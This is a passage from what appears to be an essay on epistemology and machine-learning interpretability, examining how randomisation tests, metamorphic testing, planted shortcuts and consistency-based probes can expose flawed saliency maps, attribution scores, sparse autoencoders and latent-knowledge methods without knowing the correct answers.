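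There was no reason for the espresso network to respond to baboons. An image with a cat and a dog is a harder case if the network can recognise both, because information about both animals must pass through the convolutional layers. Sixt and colleagues used LRP on such an image to explain the scores for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", and the two maps were almost identical. Nie and colleagues likewise found, over 10,000 images, that switching from one class to another changed Guided Backpropagation maps far less than gradient maps. A user could therefore learn from Guided Backpropagation that a network does not respond to baboons, but not why it scored "cat" above "dog".

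Yona and Greenfeld did not dispute that a method that ignores the network cannot explain it, but they worried that nearly every method would pass once researchers chose the task carefully. In 2018, a NeurIPS reviewer had praised the test but cautioned that it "only provides sanity checks".

### Maps that contain the image by design

Kokhlikyan and colleagues explained the mixed results for Integrated Gradients by separating the averaged gradient from the multiplication by the input. They randomised an Inception network in steps, starting from the top, and made maps with and without the multiplication. Without it, the maps looked random from the third step on, and their SSIM scores were about half those of the maps with it. The picture that survived randomisation had come from the input photograph. In the label test, removing the multiplication also removed the shape of the digits.

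On text, Integrated Gradients was sensitive to the weights either way. Kokhlikyan and colleagues used BERT, a language model they had trained further to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. When one or more layers were randomised, the maps for a sentence such as "it is such a fantastic movie" typically had close to zero similarity to the original. They suggest this happens because a language model represents each word by a long list of numbers. People want one score per word, so the software adds up the scores for all the numbers, and positive and negative values cancel. The lists also lack the visible structure that survives the multiplication in a photograph. The detailed comparisons used only ten images and ten sentences, though the effect is large and has an obvious cause.

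This changes the verdict on Integrated Gradients, but I don't think it makes the multiplier a mistake. Suppose four-fifths of the pixels in a digit image are black, with value 0, as is the whole of the blank image. Then the map is zero at those pixels whatever the network's weights, so any two maps of the digit image agree on at least 80 per cent of its pixels. Zero is the correct contribution for those pixels relative to the blank image, since they are the same in both. But it would be a mistake to see the shape of the digit in the map and conclude that the network had learned to look for it. Kokhlikyan and colleagues sensibly recommend looking at maps with and without the multiplier.

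Their analysis does not change the conclusion about Guided Backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM, because neither method multiplies by the input image. Both failed for the other reasons described above.

### How much should a map change?

Alexander Binder and colleagues objected in 2023 to randomising networks from the top down. They had noticed that several methods do badly on this test but well on occlusion tests, in which researchers hide the pixels that a map marks as important and measure how much the prediction changes.

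In the cascading test, the lower layers keep their trained weights until the end, so the same units respond strongly to the same parts of the image. Binder and colleagues showed that units with large outputs will probably still contribute strongly to the score after the layers above them are randomised. Suppose two units have outputs of 10 and 1, and the weights connecting them to the score are replaced with independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. The first unit will still have the larger effect, positive or negative, about 94 per cent of the time. Even a perfect map should therefore still emphasise the pixels that excite that unit, so a method whose maps change more is not necessarily better.

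This is a good reason not to rank methods by how fast their maps change, but it is a weaker defence of methods whose maps barely change. The maps also failed to distinguish the cat from the spaniel, which were two classes in the same trained network, with no randomisation involved.

In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) tested whether large outputs explain the insensitivity. They made maps from only the strongest 10 per cent of the active units in a layer of VGG-16, and from only the weakest 10 per cent. The two maps differed when they started from a low layer, but both were much like the original when they started from a high layer. Strong units therefore cannot be the main reason why these methods ignore the upper layers. This result does not affect Binder's point about what a perfect map would do.

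The similarity measures cause another problem. A program that ignored both the image and the network and printed new random noise each time would pass the test perfectly, because no two of its maps would be alike. Binder and colleagues showed that uninformative maps can easily get good scores. Plain gradients may do well partly because their maps are already noisy. How the test treats sign changes also matters. Sixt and colleagues found that randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of an LRP map without changing its pattern, so they compared the original map with both the new map and its negative, and used the higher similarity score. Otherwise, a sign change alone might have made the method seem to pass.

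Researchers still use the original procedure without these precautions. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image classifier with built-in saliency maps and applies the cascading test with rank correlation. The paper takes the low similarity to suggest that the marked regions are the ones the model uses, but the noise-printing program would have produced similarity at least as low.

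Anna Hedström and colleagues proposed two repairs in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). One averages the maps over many slightly noisy copies of each image before comparing them, to reduce the effect of random speckle. The other randomises the whole network at once and checks whether the map becomes more complex, which removes the need for a similarity measure. It assumes that a network that has learned nothing should give a less orderly map.

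Averaging deals with speckle, but not with Binder's objection that a correct map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. The complexity measure avoids this problem because it randomises every layer. However, Guided Backpropagation might pass even though its maps don't depend on the final layers. Nie and colleagues found that, with a random VGG-16, the method reproduces every fine detail of the photograph, including the background that the trained network filters out. The random network's map could well be the more complex one, which is all the method needs to pass. Testing whether the maps depend on the final layers requires randomising those layers separately or comparing the maps for two classes.

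### What the failing maps do show

Zheng and colleagues also try to explain Guided Backpropagation, LRP and two related methods with one theory. Each method discards some of the backward signals, which brings the result closer to the direction of the input. If the signal reaching a layer resembles that layer's outputs, the signal passed to the layer below will resemble the lower layer's outputs more closely, so the resemblance grows on the way down. Random weights do not disturb this process, which is why randomising the upper layers has little effect.

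The theory holds for any weights that are equally likely to point in any direction, not only for the normally distributed weights that Nie and colleagues assumed. When Zheng and colleagues drew weights evenly from a ring, the maps resembled the input about as much as with normal weights. When they drew each weight separately from between −1 and 1, which favours some directions, the resemblance was considerably weaker and the colours were distorted.

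They also present an experiment as evidence against Sixt and colleagues' theory. They set most of the weights in the upper layers to zero instead of randomising them, keeping only 0.25 per cent of the inputs to one layer, and the maps lost much of their content. They argue that the theory wrongly predicts no change, since it implies that nothing done to the top of the network can matter. I am not sure it implies this, because the theorem excludes matrices that have a column of zeros or two columns at right angles, and deleting nearly all the weights is likely to produce both. The experiment does show that these methods, though insensitive to random weights in the upper layers, are sensitive to some other changes there.

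On this theory, the maps show which information from the image got through the network, not how much each pixel mattered. That would also explain why they do well on occlusion tests. A pixel with a high value has excited many units, so hiding it is likely to disturb any decision the network makes. If a map marks both the cat and the dog, hiding everything it marks will lower the score for "cat".

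Zheng and colleagues suggest a use for maps read this way. They fed Guided Backpropagation maps back into a classifier as input images and measured how far its decision shifted. The classifier was more likely to have been right about the original image when its decision changed little. This might help someone decide which predictions to double-check. But if both the tissue and the small cross at the bottom of an X-ray had got through to the final layers, it would not show a doctor which one had led the network to call the X-ray positive.

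## Whether the randomisation tests were an internal check

Adebayo and colleagues discredited Guided Backpropagation without knowing what a correct map looked like. Roxanne could test her fuel gauge in much the same way by siphoning a bucketful of petrol out of the tank. She still would not know how much there was before or how much was left, but if the needle had not moved, she would have good reason to think that it does not follow the fuel.

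Whether the randomisation tests were an internal check depends on what "internal" means. It can mean at least three things: that the tester uses only the source's own outputs, that she uses no known correct answers, or that she belongs to the community that relies on the source.

| Check | Only the source's outputs | No known correct answers | By people who rely on the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roxanne reads her gauge twice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
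| Roxanne siphons out petrol | No | Yes | Yes |
| A mechanic uses a dipstick | No | No | No |
| Researchers randomise a network's weights | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Researchers plant shapes in images | No | No | Mostly |

Nobody could run the randomisation test with saliency maps alone. The researchers had to overwrite the network's weights and know that this had ruined its predictions. Roxanne also needs slightly more than her two readings, since she has to know that the engine was off, but she doesn't have to alter the tank. If the researchers had just made each map twice and compared the results, Guided Backpropagation would have passed, because it gives the same map every time.

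However, they did not need a correct map for any image, and this matters most in determining which errors a check can catch. They knew only how the outputs should be related, just as the surveyor knew only that her angles should add up to 180 degrees.

The testers also belonged to the field. Been Kim, one of the six authors, had helped to devise SmoothGrad, one of the methods they tested, which averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of an image. But doctors and medical researchers use saliency maps too, and the testers were outsiders to a doctor using them. Adebayo and colleagues mention a system for finding shadows in ultrasound scans that relied partly on Guided Backpropagation.

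### The argument and its premises

The case against the failing methods is a short argument:

1. An explanation of what a network relied on must depend on the network.
2. These maps hardly change when someone destroys much of the network.
3. So these maps do not indicate what the network relied on.

The opening premise, that an explanation must depend on the model, follows from what it means to explain a model. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) makes this the first requirement for methods that explain a prediction by pointing to similar training examples, because an explanation unrelated to the model can mislead people. The premise doesn't rest on studies of saliency maps, so it is independent of what the tests are checking. A church that screens visions with a doctrine based partly on earlier visions has no premise that independent.

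But the premise alone is too weak to support the conclusion. A map could depend on the network and still stay the same after a change that did not affect which pixels mattered. The argument also needs the assumption that the trained network and the damaged one rely on different things. Yona and Greenfeld questioned this for pictures that contain only a digit, and Binder and colleagues for networks whose lower layers are still intact. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, but researchers can defend it for particular tasks by studying how the networks behave, without trusting any map.

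The premise that the maps hardly change comes from experiment. The researchers produced the maps with the suspect methods, but they only compared them as pictures and did not have to believe what any of them seemed to show, so the argument is not epistemically circular. It does require trust in the software, and that trust was partly misplaced, given the bug that Sixt and colleagues later confirmed.

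The conclusion is an underminer, meaning that it removes the reason for believing a method's maps without showing that any particular map is wrong. Adebayo and colleagues consider a very small network that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two pixels. Its gradient is (w₁, w₂), which changes whenever the weights do. Suppose someone instead explains this network with a "method" that always marks the brighter pixel. In one picture x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1, and the weights are 4 and 1. The first pixel contributes 12 to the score and the second contributes 1, so the method marks the correct pixel. If the weights change to 0 and 5, the first pixel contributes nothing, but the method still marks it. Anyone who sees this loses her reason to believe the original map, even though that map was correct. She could confirm that the map was correct by checking the weights, but then she would not need it.

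How much the underminer removes depends on what people want the maps for. Adebayo and colleagues note that every explanation method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave its output the same. They recommend rejecting a method when one of its invariances conflicts with the task. For instance, a method whose maps stay the same when the training labels are shuffled is no use to someone who wants to know how CT scans relate to the correct diagnoses. A map that ignores the weights might still reflect the network's architecture, and would be acceptable to someone who wanted to know only about the architecture.

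### Testing programs without knowing the answers

Software testers had dealt with a similar problem for decades. They use the word "oracle" for a way of telling whether a program's output is correct, and the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker had pointed out that in practice they often don't have one. For example, a program might find the shortest route between two places on a large map, and nobody could easily tell whether a shorter one existed. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) suggested running the program again with the start and the destination swapped. If every road can be used in both directions, the two distances should be equal. If they differ, the program has made a mistake, even though the tester does not know the true distance.

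A relation of this kind, between the inputs and outputs of several runs, is called a metamorphic relation. In *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2004) describe a program that computes sines. The sine of an angle x equals the sine of 180° − x. The program returns 0.8415 for 57.3°, which a tester without tables or a calculator cannot judge. It then returns 0.8402 for 122.7°, so at least one output must be wrong. Wrong outputs can still satisfy the relation, as they would if the program returned 0.5 for every angle.

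The same paper describes a faulty sine program that gave the correct answer for 0, 30, 45, 60 and 90 degrees, the angles whose sines people are most likely to know. External validation with those five answers therefore found nothing wrong. The testers then applied ten metamorphic relations to each of the five angles, and 25 of these 50 checks failed, which shows that an internal check can catch errors that a small answer key misses.

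One relation, sin²x + sin²(90 − x) = 1, never failed. Subtracting any of the five angles from 90 gives another of the five, so this check used only correct outputs.

The randomisation test has the same form if we count the network as one of the inputs to the explanation method. The tester changes the network and expects the output to change, without knowing what it should change to. However, the relation between the sines is a theorem, so any violation larger than a rounding error proves that the program is faulty, whereas no known theorem gives the right amount of change for a saliency map.

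The tests also differ in which changes are most revealing. Chen, Kuo and colleagues report that relations tend to expose more faults when the second run of the program is very different from the first, because a fault is then less likely to affect both runs in the same way. This helps when the two outputs should be equal, but saliency maps should differ between runs, so a drastic change to the network makes the test easier to pass. Guided Backpropagation, for example, is more likely to fail the test if researchers leave the early layers unchanged.

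*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) uses metamorphic relations to test SHAP and LIME, two popular methods that score how much each feature of the data contributed to a prediction. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb trained 85 models to predict house prices in California and 85 to predict wine quality, and kept those whose error was within 15 per cent of the best model's. They then changed one feature at a time. Changing the feature with the highest score should affect the prediction more than changing the one with the lowest. This did not happen in 6 per cent of the housing tests for both methods, and in 26 per cent of the wine tests for SHAP and 20 per cent for LIME. Changing a feature with a score near zero should make almost no difference, but for between 26 and 33 per cent of such features, it noticeably affected either the prediction or the explanation.

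Spieker and colleagues treat a violation as a reason to investigate further and do not conclude that the explanation was wrong in every case. A feature that matters little alone may matter in combination with others, and changing one feature can produce a house or a wine unlike any in the data. They also say they check internal consistency, although the predictions they compare with the explanations come from the models, not from SHAP or LIME. Their check is internal in the same sense as the randomisation test, because they did not need a correct explanation for any prediction.

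### Did the practice correct itself?

Alston's account of doxastic practices fits the use of saliency maps fairly well. The inputs are a trained network and a picture, and the outputs are beliefs such as "the network relied on the beak". Each explanation method is one of the practice's functions from inputs to outputs. The overrider system has included the randomisation test since 2018, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists the test and several later variants in its catalogue of ways to evaluate explanations. On this reading, practitioners improved their own overriders, much as people improved theirs for vision when they learned that shapes at dusk are misleading.

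The correction could also be called external, because the researchers relied on programming, statistics and their eyesight, none of which they had learned from saliency maps. On this reading, the case is more like using arithmetic to reject a wrong count of chairs.

The correction came from outside if the practice is reading saliency maps, and from within if it is the study of neural networks in general. Alston gives us no reason to insist on either description, since he thought that how finely to divide practices was partly a matter of taste. But calling it self-correction could give a false impression of what other practices can do. The test worked because the researchers could change what the maps were supposed to describe, and could tell that they had changed it without consulting a map. Mystics cannot do either. A person can move a chair and notice that her visual experience changes,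 but she knows that she has moved it only because she sees and feels it move. So it seems better to say that the correction came from outside and that the practice then adopted it as an overrider.

The case also differs from the ones Alston had in mind. His overriders usually remove a single belief, such as the belief that there is an elephant behind the hedge. The randomisation test discredited whole methods at once, while people kept using others. Alston was also concerned that contradictions among a practice's outputs might disqualify it. The problem with Guided Backpropagation was that its maps agreed when they should have differed, so anyone who judged the methods by how rarely their maps conflicted would have preferred it to the plain gradient.

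Some philosophers have applied reliabilism to computers. *Grounds for trust* (2019) defends "computational reliabilism", on which researchers are justified in believing the results of a computer simulation if the simulation is a reliable process, meaning one that mostly gives trustworthy results. *Beyond transparency* (2025) applies the idea to algorithms more generally. On this view, people can judge an algorithm's reliability without understanding its inner workings, by using "reliability indicators" such as formal methods, performance metrics and the competence of the experts who built it.

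This works best when people can also find out how often the algorithm is right. A hospital can check a tumour classifier's results against biopsies, but it cannot check the explanations in the same way because, as *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) points out, there is typically no definitive standard to compare them with. The randomisation test can serve as a reliability indicator for an explanation method, but it is much more useful for ruling methods out. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes sensitivity to the model's parameters as necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

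Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, consider whether explanations can in turn indicate a medical AI's reliability. They think explanations can hardly do this for the AI alone, but might for the AI and its user together. A patient might reasonably trust a doctor who uses an AI but does not trust it completely. This can work only if the explanations sometimes give the doctor a reason to object. If the maps neatly outline the tissue whatever the network relied on, she will seldom find such a reason, and the maps may make her less watchful than she would be without them.

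### What plausibility had been testing

The older test, whether a map looked right, was a real test because a method could fail it, as plain gradients often did. But it compared the map with the viewer's own idea of what was important in the picture, which might have nothing to do with the network. In effect, viewers treated a map that marked the object as the correct answer, and some researchers did so explicitly by measuring how well maps located objects. The older test was therefore less internal than the randomisation test, at least if "internal" means using no supposedly correct answers. Its weakness was that nobody had any independent reason to think those answers were correct.

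A plausible map may even count slightly against a method. Suppose that 90 per cent of maps look right if the method follows what the network relied on, and 95 per cent look right if it only traces the outlines of objects. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should, after seeing one sensible map, be about 49 per cent confident that the method follows the network. The difference is larger where people most need the maps. If a network identifies tumours by the small cross in the X-rays, a correct map will look absurd, and a team that chose its method by how sensible the maps looked might discard the one that could have revealed the problem.

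People could have known better, since the test is easy to run and there had been warnings. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi, which showed that some methods of this family did not distinguish well between the neurons whose activity they were supposed to explain. Its readers already had some reason to distrust those methods.

Developers who had not read it are a harder case. If Goldberg is right about evidence one should have had, it matters whether other people could legitimately expect them to run the test. It seems fair to expect someone who offers a method for explaining networks to check that its explanations depend on the network, even if nobody else in the field was doing so. It would not have been fair to expect this of a doctor who had bought the software and could not change the weights. She could have asked the developers what they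 had tested, but in 2017 they would probably have shown her convincing pictures instead of test results.

Doctors who used Grad-CAM were luckier, because it later passed the randomisation tests. But if they too had relied on how the maps looked, they had no better reason for their choice at the time. On Matheson's account, their beliefs also lacked robust justification, because nobody had yet found out whether their maps depended on the network.

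## Methods that pass their checks and are still wrong

The plain gradient passed the randomisation tests, so its maps depend on the network, but they can still mark the wrong pixels. A doctor may want to know whether a network relies on the bone in an X-ray or a label in the corner, and passing the tests doesn't establish that a map would show this. Researchers can check whether it does if they already know what a network relies on, for example because they planted a shortcut in its training data.

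### A tag in the corner of the X-ray

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In one experiment, they pasted a small hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, then trained networks to sort the X-rays by age group. In other experiments, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a blurred background.

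They used no maps to confirm that each network had learned the shortcut. They added the cue to images that the network had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if more than 85 per cent moved, and normal if fewer than 10 per cent moved for every cue and class.

If a network relies on a spurious tag, the correct map for an X-ray with that tag marks only the tag. For hands, the actual maps had an SSIM with this ideal map of 0.65 to 0.67 for the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and 0.81 for Guided Backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation had failed the randomisation tests, yet it scored highest for hands, knees and dogs.

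But the researchers also gave the tagged X-rays to normal networks, which ignored the tag. The Guided Backpropagation maps still had a similarity of 0.61 to the map marking only the tag, and the other methods scored between 0.46 and 0.56. A doctor who saw the tag marked therefore could not conclude that the network was using it.

If she suspected nothing, she might look only at X-rays without the tag. On these, the Guided Backpropagation maps for spurious and normal networks had a similarity of 0.75, while the other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no method would alert an unsuspecting user to the tag, but that reads too much into the three lower scores, because their own rule of thumb counts 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. Although those maps did differ, a user with one network has no normal network to compare it with, and no map can mark a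 tag that isn't in the picture. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to score any kind of explanation on this task, and offers a more optimistic view of whether some of them can reveal an unsuspected cue.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and some saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept. A control group saw only predictions. The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues. The table gives median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

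| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious network a point lower than the normal one, so the explanations may have made them a little warier. But they still rated it 3, the middle of the scale. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning gave it a negative rating, and TCAV can test for a cue only if someone has already thought of it.

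The researchers planted a cue, so they could check the methods' output against a known answer, which ordinary users cannot do. This check works only for planted cues, and a method that detects one cue may miss another. All the map methods had trouble with the blurred background, even though the researchers knew it was there.

### Scores that add up correctly

Unlike the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP give features scores that always add up to the difference between the model's output for an input and its output for a baseline, such as a blank image or the average over the training data. This requirement is called completeness, and anyone can check it by adding up the scores. Both methods are also linear, so if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get alone.

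*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that scores with these two properties can be useless for predicting what happens when a feature changes. Suppose a bank's model awards points for income alone, and an applicant who earns £50,000 asks whether earning slightly more would help. The baseline is an income of zero. Two possible models both award 60 points at £50,000 and 20 at zero, so any complete method gives income a score of 40 under either. But between £45,000 and £55,000, the first model's award rises from 55 points to 65, while the second's falls from 65 to 55. The applicant cannot tell from the score which model the bank uses, but she could tell from the gradient, which is +1 point per thousand pounds for the first model and −1 for the second.

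Because the methods are linear, the same construction works for models with many features, built by adding up functions like these. The theorem covers any two kinds of behaviour near an input, such as rising and falling. In this example, a user's sensitivity is her worst-case chance of detecting a falling model, and her specificity is her worst-case chance of recognising a rising one. Whatever rule she applies to the scores, her specificity is at most 1 minus her sensitivity, so she could do as well by ignoring the scores and tossing a coin.

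The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about, as a blank image or a varied training set normally would. It also assumes that the possible models include some that combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line segments elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough to do this, but linear models are not, and most methods describe linear models correctly.

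Two models can also behave identically near an input and still get different scores. If the bank's first model awarded 50 points at zero income instead of 20, the applicant's score would fall from 40 to 10, even though the model would behave the same near £50,000. Scores can therefore pass the test of changing when a network's weights are randomised because the network now behaves differently somewhere the user isn't asking about.

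The theorem concerns worst-case models, which training might rarely produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also considered the simple models f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that at x = 1 a complete method gives the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time. They seem to have left out a condition, such as that the baseline values average zero. For n = 2, the sign is wrong for about 30 per cent of models if the baseline values average zero and their squares average 0.6, but for only about 2 per cent if every baseline value is 0.8.

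Their experiments are better evidence about real networks. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores showed which way to change a feature to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image result is weaker evidence against these methods than it sounds, because the test concerned single pixels and a hospital tag covers many.

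To find out what the scores had got wrong, the researchers changed the feature and ran the network again. This test requires access to the network and a chosen feature, but no known correct explanation. It can also be used instead of the scores. For ten pixels of a suspected watermark, the researchers calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 per cent of the networks that respond to it, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes a known limit on how steeply the network's output can change.

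Users might also check whether a method ranks features consistently across equally accurate models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be at once faithful, stable and complete (ordering every pair of features). If the data include a patient's height in both centimetres and inches, one good model may rely on the first and another on the second. A faithful ranking must differ between the two models, so a user who insisted on stability would reject it.

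### Readable features in a network that has learned nothing

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to study language models. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few "features" from a dictionary of many thousands. Each feature is a fixed direction in the space of these lists. Training adjusts the directions until a few at a time can reproduce the original lists fairly well. Nobody has a list of the language model's true features to compare the learned ones with.

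In one common automated check, a language model reads passages in which a feature was active and describes what they have in common. A language model then uses the description to pick out where the feature is active in other examples. If it succeeds, the feature gets a high interpretability score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the idea of the 2018 tests to this check in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In the randomised versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. They also used the models before any training. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word, even when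 a word was repeated.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. So it was possible to fail the check, but a network that had learned nothing could pass it. The randomised versions did worse in the smallest models, and Trenton Bricken and others had earlier found that the scores separated trained from random single-layer networks. Another group had found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess than from random ones.

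A random network can produce these high scores because it still responds to the same word in similar ways each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. In one untrained model, a feature was active on the word "papers", whether the text was about sandpaper, essays or a vehicle's documents. The automatic description correctly linked the feature to that word, but this isn't evidence that the network had learned something about papers. Yona and Greenfeld had made a similar point about digits.

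Heap and colleagues found a measure that did distinguish trained models from randomised ones. For each feature, they calculated the entropy of its activity over words, which is zero if the feature responds to a single word and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones, as expected if later features are more abstract. In the randomised models, it tended to stay low. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions. The researchers could discover the weakness of the original scores without knowing any true features, because they knew that the random networks had learned nothing.

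### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They also ran a test with planted features, generating 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and adding up about 20 at a time to make artificial data. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder on this data, each with the right number of features and the right number active at once.

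When every planted feature was equally common, three of the four kinds of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variation in the data but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71 per cent of the variation. TopK then recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them common ones. Anyone who looked only at how well the autoencoders reproduced the data would have missed these failures.

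On real language models, whose features are unknown, they compared ordinary autoencoders with three restricted versions. An autoencoder's encoder computes which features are active, and its decoder stores their directions. One version kept a random encoder fixed throughout training, and another kept a random decoder fixed. In the third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points.

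The soft-frozen version did about as well as the ordinary one on every measure. It explained 79 per cent of the variation, compared with 85, and its descriptions were 88 per cent accurate, compared with 90. It did as well or better in a test that edited facts inside the model, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there.

But the soft-frozen autoencoder is not very random. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular true feature. Turning it 37 degrees towards that feature raises their cosine similarity from about 0 to 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, so the autoencoder could have learned a good deal. The versions with a fully frozen part did clearly worse on two measures. They explained about 60 per cent of the variation, and they scored between 0.57 and 0.63 on factual editing, compared with 0.72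 or more for the ordinary version. Even these versions were partly trained, since only one part was frozen.

The results are more damaging for sparse probing, which tests whether any single feature can separate, say, positive reviews from negative ones. The version with a frozen random decoder was right 70 per cent of the time, the same as the ordinary one, and the version with a random encoder was right 65 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, and do not conclude that autoencoders are useless. There would be better evidence for a new design if it clearly beat the random versions. Researchers could make that comparison without knowing the true features, all of which they had to know for the artificial test.

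### Looking for truth by its consistency

Some researchers have used consistency to find a model's knowledge as well as to check it. A language model may output a common misconception even if its internal activity contains the right answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to extract such answers with a method called contrast-consistent search, without labeling any statement true or false.

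They turned each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and recorded the model's internal activity for each. They subtracted the average activity for all the "Yes" statements from each of those, and did the same for "No", so that the final word alone would not separate them. Then they trained a probe, a simple formula that turns the activity into a probability that the statement is true. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for the two statements, training makes this loss as small as possible:

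(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The second penalises a probe that satisfies the first by always answering 0.5. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

Across ten datasets, the probes averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers corrected for bias towards one answer. (These averages leave out one of the six models, which had trained on most of the datasets.) Probes trained with the correct answers reached 83.7 per cent. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's did not fall.

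Like the poultry farmer, anyone who uses the probe still has to find out which of its two groups to label true. Burns and colleagues evaluated the probe with whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, which required the correct answers. They suggested that conjunctions could in principle settle the labelling without those answers, since "A and B" is true only if both parts are.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

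The ambiguity is much larger than a choice between two mirror images. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any way of dividing questions into two groups can satisfy the requirement perfectly. Suppose a probe answers "yes" to every question with an even number of letters and "no" to the rest. For each question, it gives one statement a probability of 1 and the other 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. With 20 questions, there are 2²⁰ possible sets of answers, more than a million, and each has a probe with a perfect score.

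They also proved that any probe can be changed to give any set of answers without changing its loss. The change replaces p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ for each question whose answer should flip. The loss stays the same only in a corrected version, because the original slightly favours low probabilities. For example, changing 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 leaves the first term of the original loss at 0.01 but reduces the second from 0.04 to 0.01.

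The test for linear functions left far fewer possibilities because it related the answers to different questions to each other. Contrast-consistent search relates each statement only to its own negation, so learning that cats are mammals doesn't help determine whether whales are.

The proofs do not show that training would find such a probe. A real probe is a simple formula and may be unable to count letters. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what probes learn in practice. They gave a language model, Chinchilla, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. They then trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values. Many of them learned to identify the added word with 100 per cent accuracy. Two standard methods for finding the main pattern in data also picked out the added word, and their accuracy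 on the reviews fell to about 50 per cent.

Because the words were random, a probe that follows them perfectly will classify roughly half the reviews correctly. The researchers could therefore have exposed the error without knowing whether any review was positive, as long as they knew which word they had added to each one.

Real text rarely ends in "Banana", so the researchers next added an opinion, again chosen at random, from an imaginary expert called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion of the film, not the reviewer's. The researchers had to make Alice repeat her opinion more emphatically to get a similarly clear result with a model trained to follow instructions. In another experiment, they described Alice's general position in the same words each time and never stated her opinion of a particular example. Almost half the probes still predicted her opinion on articles about companies,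 though the probes did fairly well on other topics.

Alice is the most worrying case because her opinions are consistent in the same way that truth is. She thinks each film is either good or bad, and never both. If a model represents both what is true and what some character believes, consistency alone cannot separate the two. Consistency may also have contributed little to the success of contrast-consistent search. According to a comparison the paper cites, a standard method that finds the direction in which the activity varies most, without requiring consistency, was 97 to 98 per cent as effective in the original experiments.

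### Consistency across many questions

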